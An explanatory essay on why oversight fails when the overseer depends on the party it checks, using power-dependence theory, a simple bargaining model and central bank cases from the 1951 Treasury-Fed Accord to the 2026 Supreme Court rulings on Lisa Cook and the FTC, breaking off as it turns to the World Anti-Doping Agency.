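# Why oversight fails when the overseen party controls what the overseer depends on

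## What oversight is, and how dependence weakens it

Oversight means that one party checks another and has the right to stop it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used that right when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

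An overseer is a regulator, board, evaluator or other body whose job is to check another party and, where needed, stop it. Its *formal power* is what law, a charter or a contract entitles it to do, such as withdraw a licence, levy a fine, dismiss an executive or refuse a certificate. Its *effective power* is what it can do without losing more than it gains. Effective power can fall far short of formal power when the overseer, or the public it protects, has a *critical dependency*, meaning that it needs something the overseen party controls and cannot soon get it elsewhere. The resource may be staff, capital, data, access to a system, or a service that people use every day. The overseen party here includes the owners, lenders and staff who act with it, because they, rather than its management, often control the resource.

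A *withholding threat* is the prospect, spoken or unspoken, that the overseen party will remove a resource the overseer depends on if the overseer acts. *Forbearance* is an overseer's choice to delay, reduce or waive a sanction it could have imposed. Forbearance can have innocent causes, such as weak evidence, minor harm or unclear law, and much of the difficulty in studying any real case is telling these apart from fear of losing the resource.

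### Power as the other side's dependence

The standard account of why dependence confers power comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person or group simply has, as when a researcher draws up a list of the powerful people in a town. The same person dominates one neighbour and defers to another, so power has to be a property of the relation. Emerson defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

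Pab = Dba

B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about the goals that A can help or hinder. It falls as B finds other ways to reach them, taking into account what B would have to give up to use them. For example, a home builder who badly wants a loan depends heavily on the only lender in town, and much less once a second lender opens. Emerson left the exact function to be determined by experiment.

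B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab), so each side can have a great deal of power over the other at once. A hospital needs its licence, and the inspector who could revoke it needs somewhere for the patients to go. Emerson called the difference between the two powers the power advantage. Even when it is zero, each side can still exert strong control over the other.

Emerson's scheme also covers formal power, since he treated authority as power that a group backs. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would side with the dean, but they would side with the lecturer if the dean used the same sanctions to get a car polished. Similarly, a regulator's order to close a plant has force because courts, police and ministers will back it. If they also need what the plant makes, their support for the order weakens.

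Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. An organisation depends on resources that other organisations hold, and those organisations want different things from it. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, regard this point about conflicting demands as arguably the theory's most distinctive insight, and one that later scholars widely neglected. It fits overseers fairly well. The legislature sets the overseer's budget, the public expects protection, and the regulated industry supplies the data and most of the people who understand it. Pleasing any one of them may mean losing the support of another.

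Pfeffer and Salancik also named the resources that matter: money and physical goods, information, and social legitimacy. They thought legitimacy counted mainly when whoever conferred it also controlled information or material goods. Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that they considered a resource critical if the organisation could not keep functioning without it, which has little to do with what it costs. An evaluator, for example, may pay nothing for access to a system and still be unable to work without it. Nienhüser also takes from their book a warning that compliance invites more demands, because other actors read the success of one demand as a sign that the next will succeed.

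The evidence for resource dependence theory is decent, but it comes mainly from studies of companies rather than regulators. Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are more cautious, because the early results on mergers and shared directors came from whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. The book that introduced the theory reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries, although American law has forbidden firms in the same industry to share directors since 1914. Wry and colleagues examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority cited it only as a formality. The hypotheses that scholars did test mainly concern mergers, alliances, board seats and the replacement of executives.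 Applying the theory to regulators therefore requires separate evidence from cases of regulation.

Pfeffer and Salancik list many ways an organisation can respond to pressure, but Nienhüser points out that they never derive from their theory when it will yield and when it will resist.

### When a withholding threat works

A small bargaining model fills part of that gap. Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to impose a sanction. Acting would prevent harm worth G. The overseen party might respond by withholding a resource, which would cost the overseer or the public L, and the overseer puts the chance of that at q. It acts if

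G > qL

Suppose the overseen party can escape the sanction by withholding what the overseer depends on, as when a firm closes its local business and leaves before the fine falls due. Suppose also that the harm stops either way, because a firm that has left is no longer doing what the overseer objected to. The party loses S if it accepts the sanction, and W, in income, customers and reputation, if it withholds. It will withhold if S is greater than W, and its threat to do so is credible only then.

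Let G = 10, L = 40, S = 12 and W = 8, in arbitrary units. The party would rather lose 8 than 12, so it would withhold. The overseer would then lose 40 to prevent a harm of 10, so it does not act. The party therefore loses neither the 12 nor the 8, which is why an effective threat so often leaves no sign. The cases below change one number at a time.

| Situation | G | L | S | W | Would the party withhold? | Net result of acting | Overseer |
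| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 12 | 8 | Yes | −30 | Stays still |
| A substitute exists | 10 | 6 | 12 | 8 | Yes | +4 | Acts |
| Milder sanction | 10 | 40 | 5 | 8 | No | +10 | Acts |
| Withholding costs the party more | 10 | 40 | 12 | 15 | No | +10 | Acts |

A *substitute* is another source of the resource that is available soon enough to matter. In the second row, the party still withholds the resource, but the overseer can bear the loss. In the third row, the overseer's loss from withholding is as large as before, but the threat is not credible because the party would lose 8 to avoid a sanction of 5.

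So a harsher penalty can be harder to use. A legislature that sees a regulator never fining anyone may respond by raising the fine. If the regulator isn't fining because the overseen party can credibly threaten to withhold what it depends on, and the larger fine is the only one it can impose, the increase moves the regulator from the third row back to the first. A regulator with a range of penalties can choose one just under W, but one whose only real power is to revoke a sole supplier's licence or dismiss a chief executive cannot.

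But a fine must also exceed what the party earns from the conduct, or the party will pay it and carry on. If the conduct earns 6, a fine of 7 is both usable and large enough to deter the conduct. If it earns 9, no fine meets both conditions until somebody raises W.

Emerson's scheme gives exactly four ways to rebalance a relation. The weaker side can reduce its dependence, L, by wanting the resource less or finding another source. The stronger side's dependence, W, rises if it comes to value what the weaker side offers more highly or loses its other sources of it. Emerson's example of closing off the stronger side's alternatives is the coalition, and the historic case is organised labour. Regulators in several countries do something similar if they act together and leave a firm nowhere to move.

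The model also assumes that the overseer knows S and W as the party sees them, which is seldom true in real cases. With G at 10 and L at 40, the overseer will act only if it puts the chance of withholding below 25 per cent. If it puts the chance at 30 per cent, the expected loss is 12, which is more than G, so it does not act, even though seven times in ten the party would have complained but accepted the sanction. A party therefore gains by appearing more willing to withhold than it is.

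The problem is bigger if the harm continues after the party leaves, because the party can carry on elsewhere or outlast the order. Then the overseer gets G only when the party does not withhold, and the condition becomes (1 − q)G > qL. If the party is certain to withhold, even the substitute that cuts L to 6 no longer helps, because the overseer loses 6 and prevents nothing. A sanction still works if it is mild enough that the party stays.

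Who bears L also matters. If the public would bear all 40, an overseer that does not impose the sanction is serving the public's interest, given the existing dependency. The mistake was made earlier, by whoever let the dependency grow. If 35 of the 40 would instead fall on the overseer, through its budget or its officials' careers, the public would lose 5 and gain 10 from the sanction, but the overseer would have strong reason to avoid it.

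### Threat, anticipation and decay

Dependence weakens oversight most visibly through open threats. Someone says in a letter, a newspaper briefing or a meeting what will happen if the overseer goes ahead. Open threats are fairly easy to study because they have dates, so a historian can compare what the overseer planned beforehand with what it did afterwards. They can still mislead, because some are bluffs and an overseer that was already unwilling to act may use a threat as an excuse.

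An overseer may hold back in anticipation of harm even when nobody has threatened it. The best-known theorist of this restraint is the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that many market reforms bring their own punishment, in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises the reasoning: a government can only induce people to invest or hire, not command them, so it drops attractive policies that would make them stop. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, stress that this pressure comes from thousands of firms deciding separately whether an investment will pay, and needs no organised effort by business. In the bargaining model, a firm that stops investing because the returns have gone gives up nothing by withholding, so W is about zero and the danger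 is credible even if nobody voices it.

Lindblom's critics replied that his argument predicts too much business influence, since market democracies differ widely in how they treat business and governments sometimes act against the wishes of most firms. Hacker and Pierson accept the objection but keep the mechanism, arguing that the strength of the pressure varies, above all with how easily firms can move. They argue that before the Great Depression, American states held back from social legislation for fear that capital would move to neighboring states. The Depression shifted policy to the federal level, where firms could escape it only by leaving the country, and business lost much of the influence it had held without lobbying. It then had to lobby openly against the Social Security Act, which passed. The Depression also changed a good deal else, so this history illustrates the mechanism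 but is weak evidence of its strength.

*Bringing Power Back In* (Paster, 2015) reviews two statistical tests of Lindblom's theory, both on corporate taxes, which gave mixed results. Quinn and Shapiro found that tax cuts in the United States were associated with business money in elections but not with falls in investment, which counts against Lindblom. Swank, using data from 16 rich democracies, found that low investment did lead to tax cuts, though the effect was small, and stronger in economic crises. Paster thinks there are so few studies because, under the theory, officials defer without being asked, so researchers have no obvious event to look for.

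Hacker and Pierson suggest that the final choice between two options reveals little about influence, because the important step may have been removing a third option long before. What an actor wanted before it began to calculate strategically is better evidence than what it eventually proposed. For an overseer, that evidence is in staff recommendations, early drafts, and sanctions it costed and then dropped.

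An overseer can also lose its own capacity slowly, with no confrontation to anticipate. Its inspectors leave for better pay in the industry. It stops collecting its own measurements because the company's are good and free. Each step may be sensible, but together they remove the ability to do the work itself, which is the nearest substitute any overseer has. L can rise from 6 to 40 this way without anyone deciding to give up a power.

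Decay also affects G. An overseer that can no longer see a harm cannot weigh it, and one that can demonstrate only 3 of the 10 will not act even when L is 6 and withholding is certain. Nienhüser lists ways organisations fend off outside demands, including controlling information, supplying their own experts and helping to define the criteria by which others judge their compliance. All of these are easier when the overseer has no measurements of its own. According to Birhane, Angius and colleagues in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, AI research has moved some way towards this kind of dependence. They cite work arguing that a few companies' control of data, computing power, expertise and funding makes critical research hard to do without them.

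### What expected forbearance does to the party

So far we have treated the overseen party's conduct as fixed, but in practice the party chooses it, knowing something about what the overseer can do without too much harm to itself. In work from around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described the consequences for state-owned firms under socialism. He used the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of a firm whose managers expect the state to cover its losses. Such managers care less about costs and ask for investments they cannot use well, since somebody else will pay if the project fails. The expectation of a rescue causes this damage, so it begins before any rescue takes place.

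Waiving a sanction can encourage risk in the same way as a rescue. Suppose a party faces a gamble with even odds, which gains it 8 if it succeeds and should bring a sanction of 12 if it fails. If the party is sure the overseer will impose the sanction, it expects to gain 4 and lose 6, so it avoids the gamble. With a certain waiver, it expects to gain 4 and lose nothing. The gamble becomes worth taking once the party puts the chance of a waiver above one in three, so an overseer can encourage the risk without always waiving sanctions.

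A party that expects forbearance also has a reason to make itself harder to replace, which it can do by buying its rivals or building systems that nobody else can run. Davis and Cobb mention growing too big to fail as one tactic for escaping dependence on others, and say it had recently worked well for several giant American financial firms. An overseer might try to break the cycle by announcing that it will never forbear again. But the overseer still has 10 to gain and 40 to lose, so nobody has much reason to believe the announcement. It becomes believable only once a substitute, a usable milder sanction or a higher W changes those amounts.

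### How this differs from regulatory capture

Many people would call all of this regulatory capture, which is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries seek out regulation and use it for their own benefit, typically to keep competitors out. Later writers extended the idea to rules that are too weak. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count a shift away from the public interest as capture only if the industry brought it about through its own intent and action. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

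Capture in this sense can happen without critical dependency. Wei and colleagues describe a cultural form in which officials and industry share backgrounds, friends and assumptions. An industry of a hundred interchangeable firms could win over its regulator this way, so that it no longer wants to act against them, even though no single firm could hurt the regulator by leaving. Dependence can also occur without capture. Officials may be hostile to the company, have a sound case against it and want to act, but hold back because the consequences would be too harmful.

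The boundary is not always clear. Wei and colleagues count private threats among the mechanisms of capture, though they set them aside as less relevant to the United States. By their definition, a threat that produced a bad policy would count as capture. The overlap also appears in the data. Birhane and colleagues sorted capture in AI into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most frequent justifications included claims that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest is at stake. A minister who is told that the country will lose its AI industry if rules are strict is hearing both an argument and a warning about withholding, and a count of news stories cannot separate the two. The researchers call their work descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

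Better evidence comes from what happens when the dependency changes. If a second supplier appears and the overseer soon imposes a sanction it had been putting off, dependence was probably the reason for the delay, since a captured overseer would have no new reason to act. A dependent overseer also spares the party it cannot replace while punishing smaller ones for the same conduct, whereas a captured one tends to favour the whole industry or its established firms. Rules that shut out newcomers suggest capture, because fear of losing a resource explains a withheld sanction better than it explains a deliberate barrier to entry. Internal papers may settle the matter if they show that officials thought the sanction was deserved and recorded what the overseer would lose by imposing it.

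What officials wrote early on is better evidence of why they held back from a sanction than what they say years later, because dependence can turn into capture. Emerson noticed that the weaker side of a relation often eases its position by changing its values, so that meeting the stronger side's demands no longer hurts. He called this cost reduction, and pointed out that it leaves the imbalance unchanged and the weaker side open to the next demand. Officials who have spent ten years too dependent on the party they oversee to sanction it may sincerely come to believe that a sanction was never a good idea.

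## Central banks and the governments they restrain

A central bank issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rates. It is an overseer because it can refuse the government cheap credit and the economic boom that many governments want before an election. Few overseers depend so heavily on the party they check. The government appoints the bank's leaders, can rewrite its statute, and issues the debt that the bank buys, sells and has to keep tradable.

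Governments accept this restraint because they need lenders to trust their money. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on a president's attempt to dismiss a central banker, recounts that Congress saw it had to "tie its own hands". Congress gave the power to create money to a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. A government can also remove this restraint. Stockholders chose 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, chartered in 1816. President Andrew Jackson could not control the bank, and in 1832 he vetoed the extension of its charter.

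### Fiscal dominance

A central bank can lose control of inflation even if nobody threatens it. Economists call it *fiscal dominance* when the government's deficits determine how much money the central bank has to create. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace gave the classic demonstration in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (1981), and the core of their argument requires only a budget identity.

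Let b be the government's debt as a share of GDP, d its primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments), r the real interest rate on the debt and g the real growth rate of the economy. Let m be the new money that the central bank creates to pay the government's bills, also as a share of GDP. Each year interest adds rb to the debt ratio, and growth takes about gb off it because GDP is larger. So, approximately,

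change in b = d + (r − g)b − m

If lenders will not hold a higher ratio, the change has to be zero, and

m = d + (r − g)b

If debt is 100 per cent of GDP, the interest rate on it is 1 percentage point above the growth rate and the primary deficit is 3 per cent of GDP, the central bank has to create money worth 4 per cent of GDP every year. If the public holds central-bank money worth 10 per cent of GDP, that adds 40 per cent to the stock of money each year, and prices rise nearly as fast. Actual inflation would be higher still, because people hold less of a currency that is losing its value.

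If the central bank holds out for ten years, creating no money while lenders absorb the whole deficit, the debt ratio climbs to about 142 per cent. Keeping it there then takes money creation of 4.4 per cent of GDP instead of 4, so tight money now leads to higher inflation later. In one version of Sargent and Wallace's model, inflation is higher even at the start, because people foresee the later money creation and get rid of their cash early.

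All this assumes that the deficit is fixed and the central bank gives way. If the bank can credibly refuse forever, the government has to raise taxes, cut spending or default, which is why Wallace likened the contest to a game of chicken. The bank is weak in that game because a default would ruin the commercial banks that hold the debt, and it exists partly to protect them. In the bargaining model, the treasury can withhold the taxes that make its bonds safe, and L is a banking crisis.

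The equation also explains why governments ask for lower interest rates more often than for printed money. At a debt of 100 per cent of GDP, each percentage point cut from r saves the government 1 per cent of GDP a year once it has refinanced its old debt. If g exceeds r, as it did in the United States for much of the period after 1945, the debt term becomes negative. With r − g at −1 per cent, the same government could run a primary deficit of 1 per cent of GDP indefinitely without help from the central bank.

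### The wartime peg and the 1951 Accord

In April 1942 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, committed to holding the rate on short-term Treasury bills at three-eighths of 1 per cent. It also kept the yield on long-term government bonds from rising above 2.5 per cent. To hold these rates, it created new money to buy whatever bills and bonds private investors would not hold at those prices. Federal debt held by the public reached about 106 per cent of GDP in 1946. The Fed stopped fixing the bill rate in 1947 but kept the ceiling on bond yields.

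No law required the ceiling, and the Fed could have stopped buying bonds at any time. It continued because it feared what falling bond prices would do to the banks and to the Treasury's ability to refinance the war debt. President Truman, who had seen Liberty bonds lose value after the First World War, regarded the ceiling as a promise to bondholders. The Fed also had less reason to abandon the ceiling during the recession of 1948–49, when consumer prices fell and investors wanted bonds, so the ceiling was easy to maintain for a time.

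The Korean War changed that. By early 1951 consumer prices were rising at an annualised rate of around 20 per cent, and Marriner Eccles, a former Fed chairman who still sat on its Board, told Congress that the policy made the banking system "an engine of inflation". Robert Hetzel and Ralph Leach reconstruct what followed in *The Treasury-Fed Accord* (2001). On 31 January Truman called the Fed's whole monetary policy committee to the White House. The administration then announced that the Fed had pledged to support the bond market for as long as the emergency lasted, although the committee had made no such pledge. Eccles gave the Fed's own record of the meeting to the newspapers, and on 19 February the committee told the Treasury that it would not go on as before.

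The Treasury and the Fed announced an Accord on 4 March 1951. The Treasury offered to exchange long-term bonds for new ones that paid 2.75 per cent but that holders could not sell on the market. The Fed agreed to support bond prices for a little longer while investors adjusted.

Eccles's leak surely helped the Fed, but the Treasury also needed far less from it than in 1945. Growth and inflation had brought the debt down to about two-thirds of GDP, and the federal budget was in surplus in fiscal year 1951, so d was negative. The Fed also had an ally in Congress, Senator Paul Douglas, who had argued for its freedom since leading an inquiry into monetary policy in 1949. Even so, the Fed's chairman, Thomas McCabe, resigned within weeks. Presumably hoping for an easier relationship, Truman replaced him with William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated the Accord for the Treasury. Martin then ran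 an independent Fed for almost nineteen years.

### Nixon's pressure on Burns

Federal debt had fallen below 30 per cent of GDP by 1970, when Arthur Burns became chairman of the Fed, so fiscal dominance explains little of what happened next. Richard Nixon wanted low unemployment before the 1972 election and blamed tight money for his defeat in 1960. Burns was a longtime adviser to Nixon and valued his access to him.

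*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (2006), by Burton Abrams, draws on Nixon's office recordings, which make this an unusually well documented case. Nixon pressed for faster money growth and told Burns to kick his colleagues on the committee "up the rump a little". In December 1971 Burns rang to report that the Fed had cut its lending rate to banks. White House aides had also threatened Burns openly that summer by planting newspaper stories that he was seeking a pay rise while urging restraint on everyone else, and that Nixon was considering enlarging the Fed's Board, which would have let the president outvote its existing members.

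The Fed's main interest rate fell from about 5.5 per cent in August 1971 to 3.3 per cent in February 1972. Consumer prices rose 3.4 per cent in 1972, nearly 9 per cent in 1973 and more than 12 per cent in 1974.

The tapes prove that Nixon pressed Burns and that Burns wanted to please him, but they are weaker evidence that the pressure caused the rate cuts. Unemployment was close to 6 per cent, and Burns sincerely thought that union wage demands were driving inflation and that monetary policy could not cure it without too much economic harm. The wage and price controls that Nixon imposed in August 1971 held measured inflation down through the election, which made low rates look safe, and the later jump in food and oil prices would have hurt under any chairman. Burns gave a different explanation in a 1979 lecture, *The Anguish of Central Banking*, saying that the Fed had the power to stop the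 inflation but did not use it because it too was caught up in the political currents of the time. This is close to an admission of forbearance, although Burns blamed the climate of opinion more than any one president.

### Turkey's dismissed governors

In Turkey, the government replaced the overseer instead of trying to intimidate it. A 2001 law gave the central bank control over interest rates and barred it from lending to the treasury. In 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, decrees let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint the governor on his own and weakened the governor's fixed term. Erdoğan held that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of what almost all economists believe. In July 2019 he removed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, after complaining that Çetinkaya would not cut rates.

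| Governor | Left office | Policy rate on arrival and departure | Annual inflation on departure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | 7.5% to 24% | 17% |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | 24% to 10.25% | 14% |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | 10.25% to 19% | 16% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | June 2023 | 19% to 8.5% | 38% |

Ağbal lasted four and a half months and lost the job two days after raising the rate by two percentage points. When markets reopened, the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent. His successor, Kavcıoğlu, began cutting in September 2021. By December the policy rate was 14 per cent and inflation was 36 per cent, so the real cost of borrowing at that rate was negative. Inflation peaked at 85.5 per cent in October 2022.

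The worldwide rise in food and energy prices can account for only a small part of Turkey's 85 per cent inflation. Inflation peaked at about 12 per cent in Brazil, 8 per cent in South Africa and 11 per cent in the euro area, all of which faced the same shock and raised interest rates. Fiscal dominance does not explain it either, since Turkish public debt was only around 40 per cent of GDP in 2020. The government could not use a looming default to put pressure on the bank, but its control of the governor's job was enough to make the bank comply.

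Erdoğan reversed course after winning re-election in May 2023, with the lira weak and foreign currency reserves depleted. A new finance minister and new central bank leaders raised the policy rate to 50 per cent by March 2024. So the need for lenders' trust eventually restrained the government, but only after inflation had wiped out much of the value of Turks' lira savings.

### Independence on paper and in practice

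Economists have tried to find out whether these episodes are typical. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored each central bank's statute on 16 provisions, such as how long the governor serves, who settles disputes over policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. They also counted how often the governor changed.

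Higher legal independence scores were associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better predictor. The researchers set the threshold for concern at roughly one change every four or five years, because a governor who serves for less time than that is likely to depend on the government of the day. Argentina had averaged almost one governor a year. Turkey changed governors about as often from 2019 to 2023, although its statute still looked respectable on the main points of the legal index.

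Turnover is an awkward measure, though, because a governor who always obeys may stay for decades. Turnover may also be a result of inflation rather than a cause, since governments blame governors when prices rise. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan, using data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that high inflation makes a governor more likely to lose the job.

The best-known estimate for rich countries comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), who compared 16 of them from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, whose central banks were among the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no such pattern. Later studies of more countries have had mixed results. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) found no general relation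 between independence and inflation in more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005, whereas Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), using a fuller coding of the statutes, found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries.

Adam Posen raised a more basic objection in the 1990s. Societies that dislike inflation, especially those with a strong financial sector that loses from it, may both keep inflation low and choose independent central banks. German inflation might then have been low under any central bank law. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained almost none of the difference in inflation across 62 countries once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation, which supports this kind of doubt.

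One good way to answer this objection is to compare a single society just before and just after a reform. On 6 May 1997 the new British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Mark Spiegel compared ordinary government bonds with bonds whose payments rise with prices, and found that investors' long-run inflation expectations fell by about half a percentage point. British attitudes to inflation cannot have changed much in a few days. However, the result covers only expectations in one country, and markets may have been reacting partly to what the reform revealed about the new government.

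*Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Thomas Drechsel, 2024) also avoids comparing societies. Drechsel used archives to list personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. Since a meeting need not involve pressure, Drechsel used what historians know about Nixon and Burns to identify which surges in contact to treat as pressure in the statistical model. The model implies that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8 per cent. The direction is believable, but I would not rely on the 8 per cent figure, because the method depends on one episode that coincided with price controls and came just before an oil shock.

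*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2023), by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues, measured how financial market prices moved in the minutes around each tweet in which Donald Trump criticised the Fed during his first term. On average, traders lowered their forecasts of the Fed's interest rate after such a tweet. The effect was small, around a tenth of a percentage point in total in an early version of the study, but it means investors thought the pressure would work at least a little.

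### The rulings of 29 June 2026

In his second term Trump went further and tried to dismiss a member of the Fed's Board, which no president had done in the Fed's 111 years. The Supreme Court dealt with the attempt on the same day as a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

Congress had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed two commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the officers who exercise it at will. It also overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had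 protected the FTC. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, and those protections are now legally weak.

The Fed case concerned Lisa Cook, whose term as a governor runs to 2038. In August 2025 a Trump appointee who regulates housing finance accused her of claiming two homes at once as her principal residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour of the accusation appearing online, and five days later he announced that he was firing her. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". The Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while her lawsuit continues, on the narrow ground that Trump had not given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them.

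The majority also gave a mainly historical reason why the Fed may keep a protection that the FTC has lost. The founding generation had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States out of presidential control, on the principle that politics should not interfere with monetary policy, and the Fed continues that tradition. The opinion adds that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, even governors who were never removed would have that risk in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote".

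The dissenters thought the historical evidence was weak. Justice Thomas pointed out that the early banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, as the Fed does. Justice Barrett saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence suggests that economic consequences also mattered, since he would not risk "destabilizing the U.S. economy" by leaving the Fed's status open. The administration itself had declined to argue that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional. The fear that dismissing Fed governors could cause a run on the dollar, which does not arise with trade commissioners, probably helped the Fed as much as the historical argument did.

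The exception for the Fed is narrow, and the majority warned that it was not approving any new regulatory powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far to the general rule. It expects courts to look for founding-era parallels when other agencies ask for the same treatment, but few modern regulators will find one.

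Cook's own position is less secure than the result suggests. The Court did not define "cause" beyond saying that the threshold is substantial and depends partly on how serious the conduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It also said Trump could try again with proper procedure, and he did so in August, when the White House gave Cook three weeks to respond to the allegations, according to Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed's Cook* (2026). Her lawyers replied that there had been an "inadvertent error" and no fraud, the Washington Examiner's *Fed governor Lisa Cook defends herself against mortgage fraud allegations from White* reports.

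In October Trump set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook. All three members hold or have been chosen for posts in the administration, and one is Trump's chief economic adviser. Cook refused on 17 November to appear before the committee (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026), and her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made. The White House has set the hearing for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026) and has said that it may draw adverse inferences from her absence. Both sides have asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks*, 2026).

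The surrounding events make it hard to believe that Trump's only motive is objecting to a dishonest official, though he may have that motive too. No court has yet established what happened with the mortgages, and prosecutors have not charged Cook. Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. The Justice Department also tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, over testimony about a building renovation, until a judge threw out the subpoenas and the department dropped the case (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). In February, the Treasury secretary said that suing or investigating Kevin Warsh, Powell's nominated successor, for failing to cut rates would be "up to the President", according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

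The Fed has not obviously given way. In June 2026, with Warsh in the chair, its committee voted 12–0 against the cut that Trump wanted (Kuttner 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*). In July Trump said that he still wanted a cut but would defer to Warsh (Halaschak 2026, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike before midterm*). But the vote would have looked the same if some members had thought that inflation called for a rate rise and kept quiet.

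### What protects the Fed

The Fed does not have to ask Congress for money because it earns interest on the bonds it owns. It pays its costs from that income and sends what is left to the Treasury. When rising rates pushed the interest it owed to banks above its earnings, it lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024. It recorded the shortfall as a claim on its future profits and kept operating without an appropriation. But the Fed also funded itself under Arthur Burns, when President Nixon pressed him for looser monetary policy. Independent income removes one means of pressure, but the president still has power over appointments and Congress can still change the Fed's statute.

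Long, staggered terms give the Fed more protection. The seven governors serve for 14 years each, and one term ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in four years, though others may fall vacant early. The governors and five heads of the Fed's regional banks form the committee of twelve that sets interest rates. A president who wants to change the committee faster therefore needs governors to resign or be dismissed, which is why one contested seat matters so much. If a mortgage form from before a governor took office is sufficient cause for dismissal, most people who have ever bought a house could be vulnerable, and a 14-year term would protect a governor only until someone searched their mortgage records.

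Attacking the Fed is expensive for the government because it depends on lenders. With federal debt at about 100 per cent of GDP, an extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1 per cent of GDP a year, and the prospect of saving that same sum tempts a president to demand a cut. The Fed controls short-term rates directly, but long-term rates also reflect the inflation lenders expect, so a forced cut can raise them. On 16 July 2025, when reports spread that Trump was about to dismiss Powell, the yield on 30-year government bonds rose above 5 per cent and the dollar fell. Within about an hour, Trump said a dismissal was highly unlikely.

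Markets barely moved when Trump announced Cook's dismissal six weeks later. Perhaps investors thought that one governor made little difference, or that the courts would keep her in place. If they were counting on the courts, one safeguard weakened another. Lenders who trust the courts to protect the Fed do not sell their bonds when a president attacks it, so the bond market does little to deter the attack.

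## The World Anti-Doping Agency and the bodies that fund it

Unlike the Fed, which earns its own income, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) gets almost all its money from the bodies it has to check. WADA sets and polices the rules against performance-enhancing drugs in most international sport. Half of its budget comes from governments and half from the Olympic movement, which consists of the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the federations that run each sport and the national Olympic committees. Both funders can have reasons to want fewer positive tests. A federation loses stars and sponsors in a scandal, and a government that wants medals may protect athletes who dope or, as in Russia, help them do it.

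### Who writes the rules, who tests and who judges

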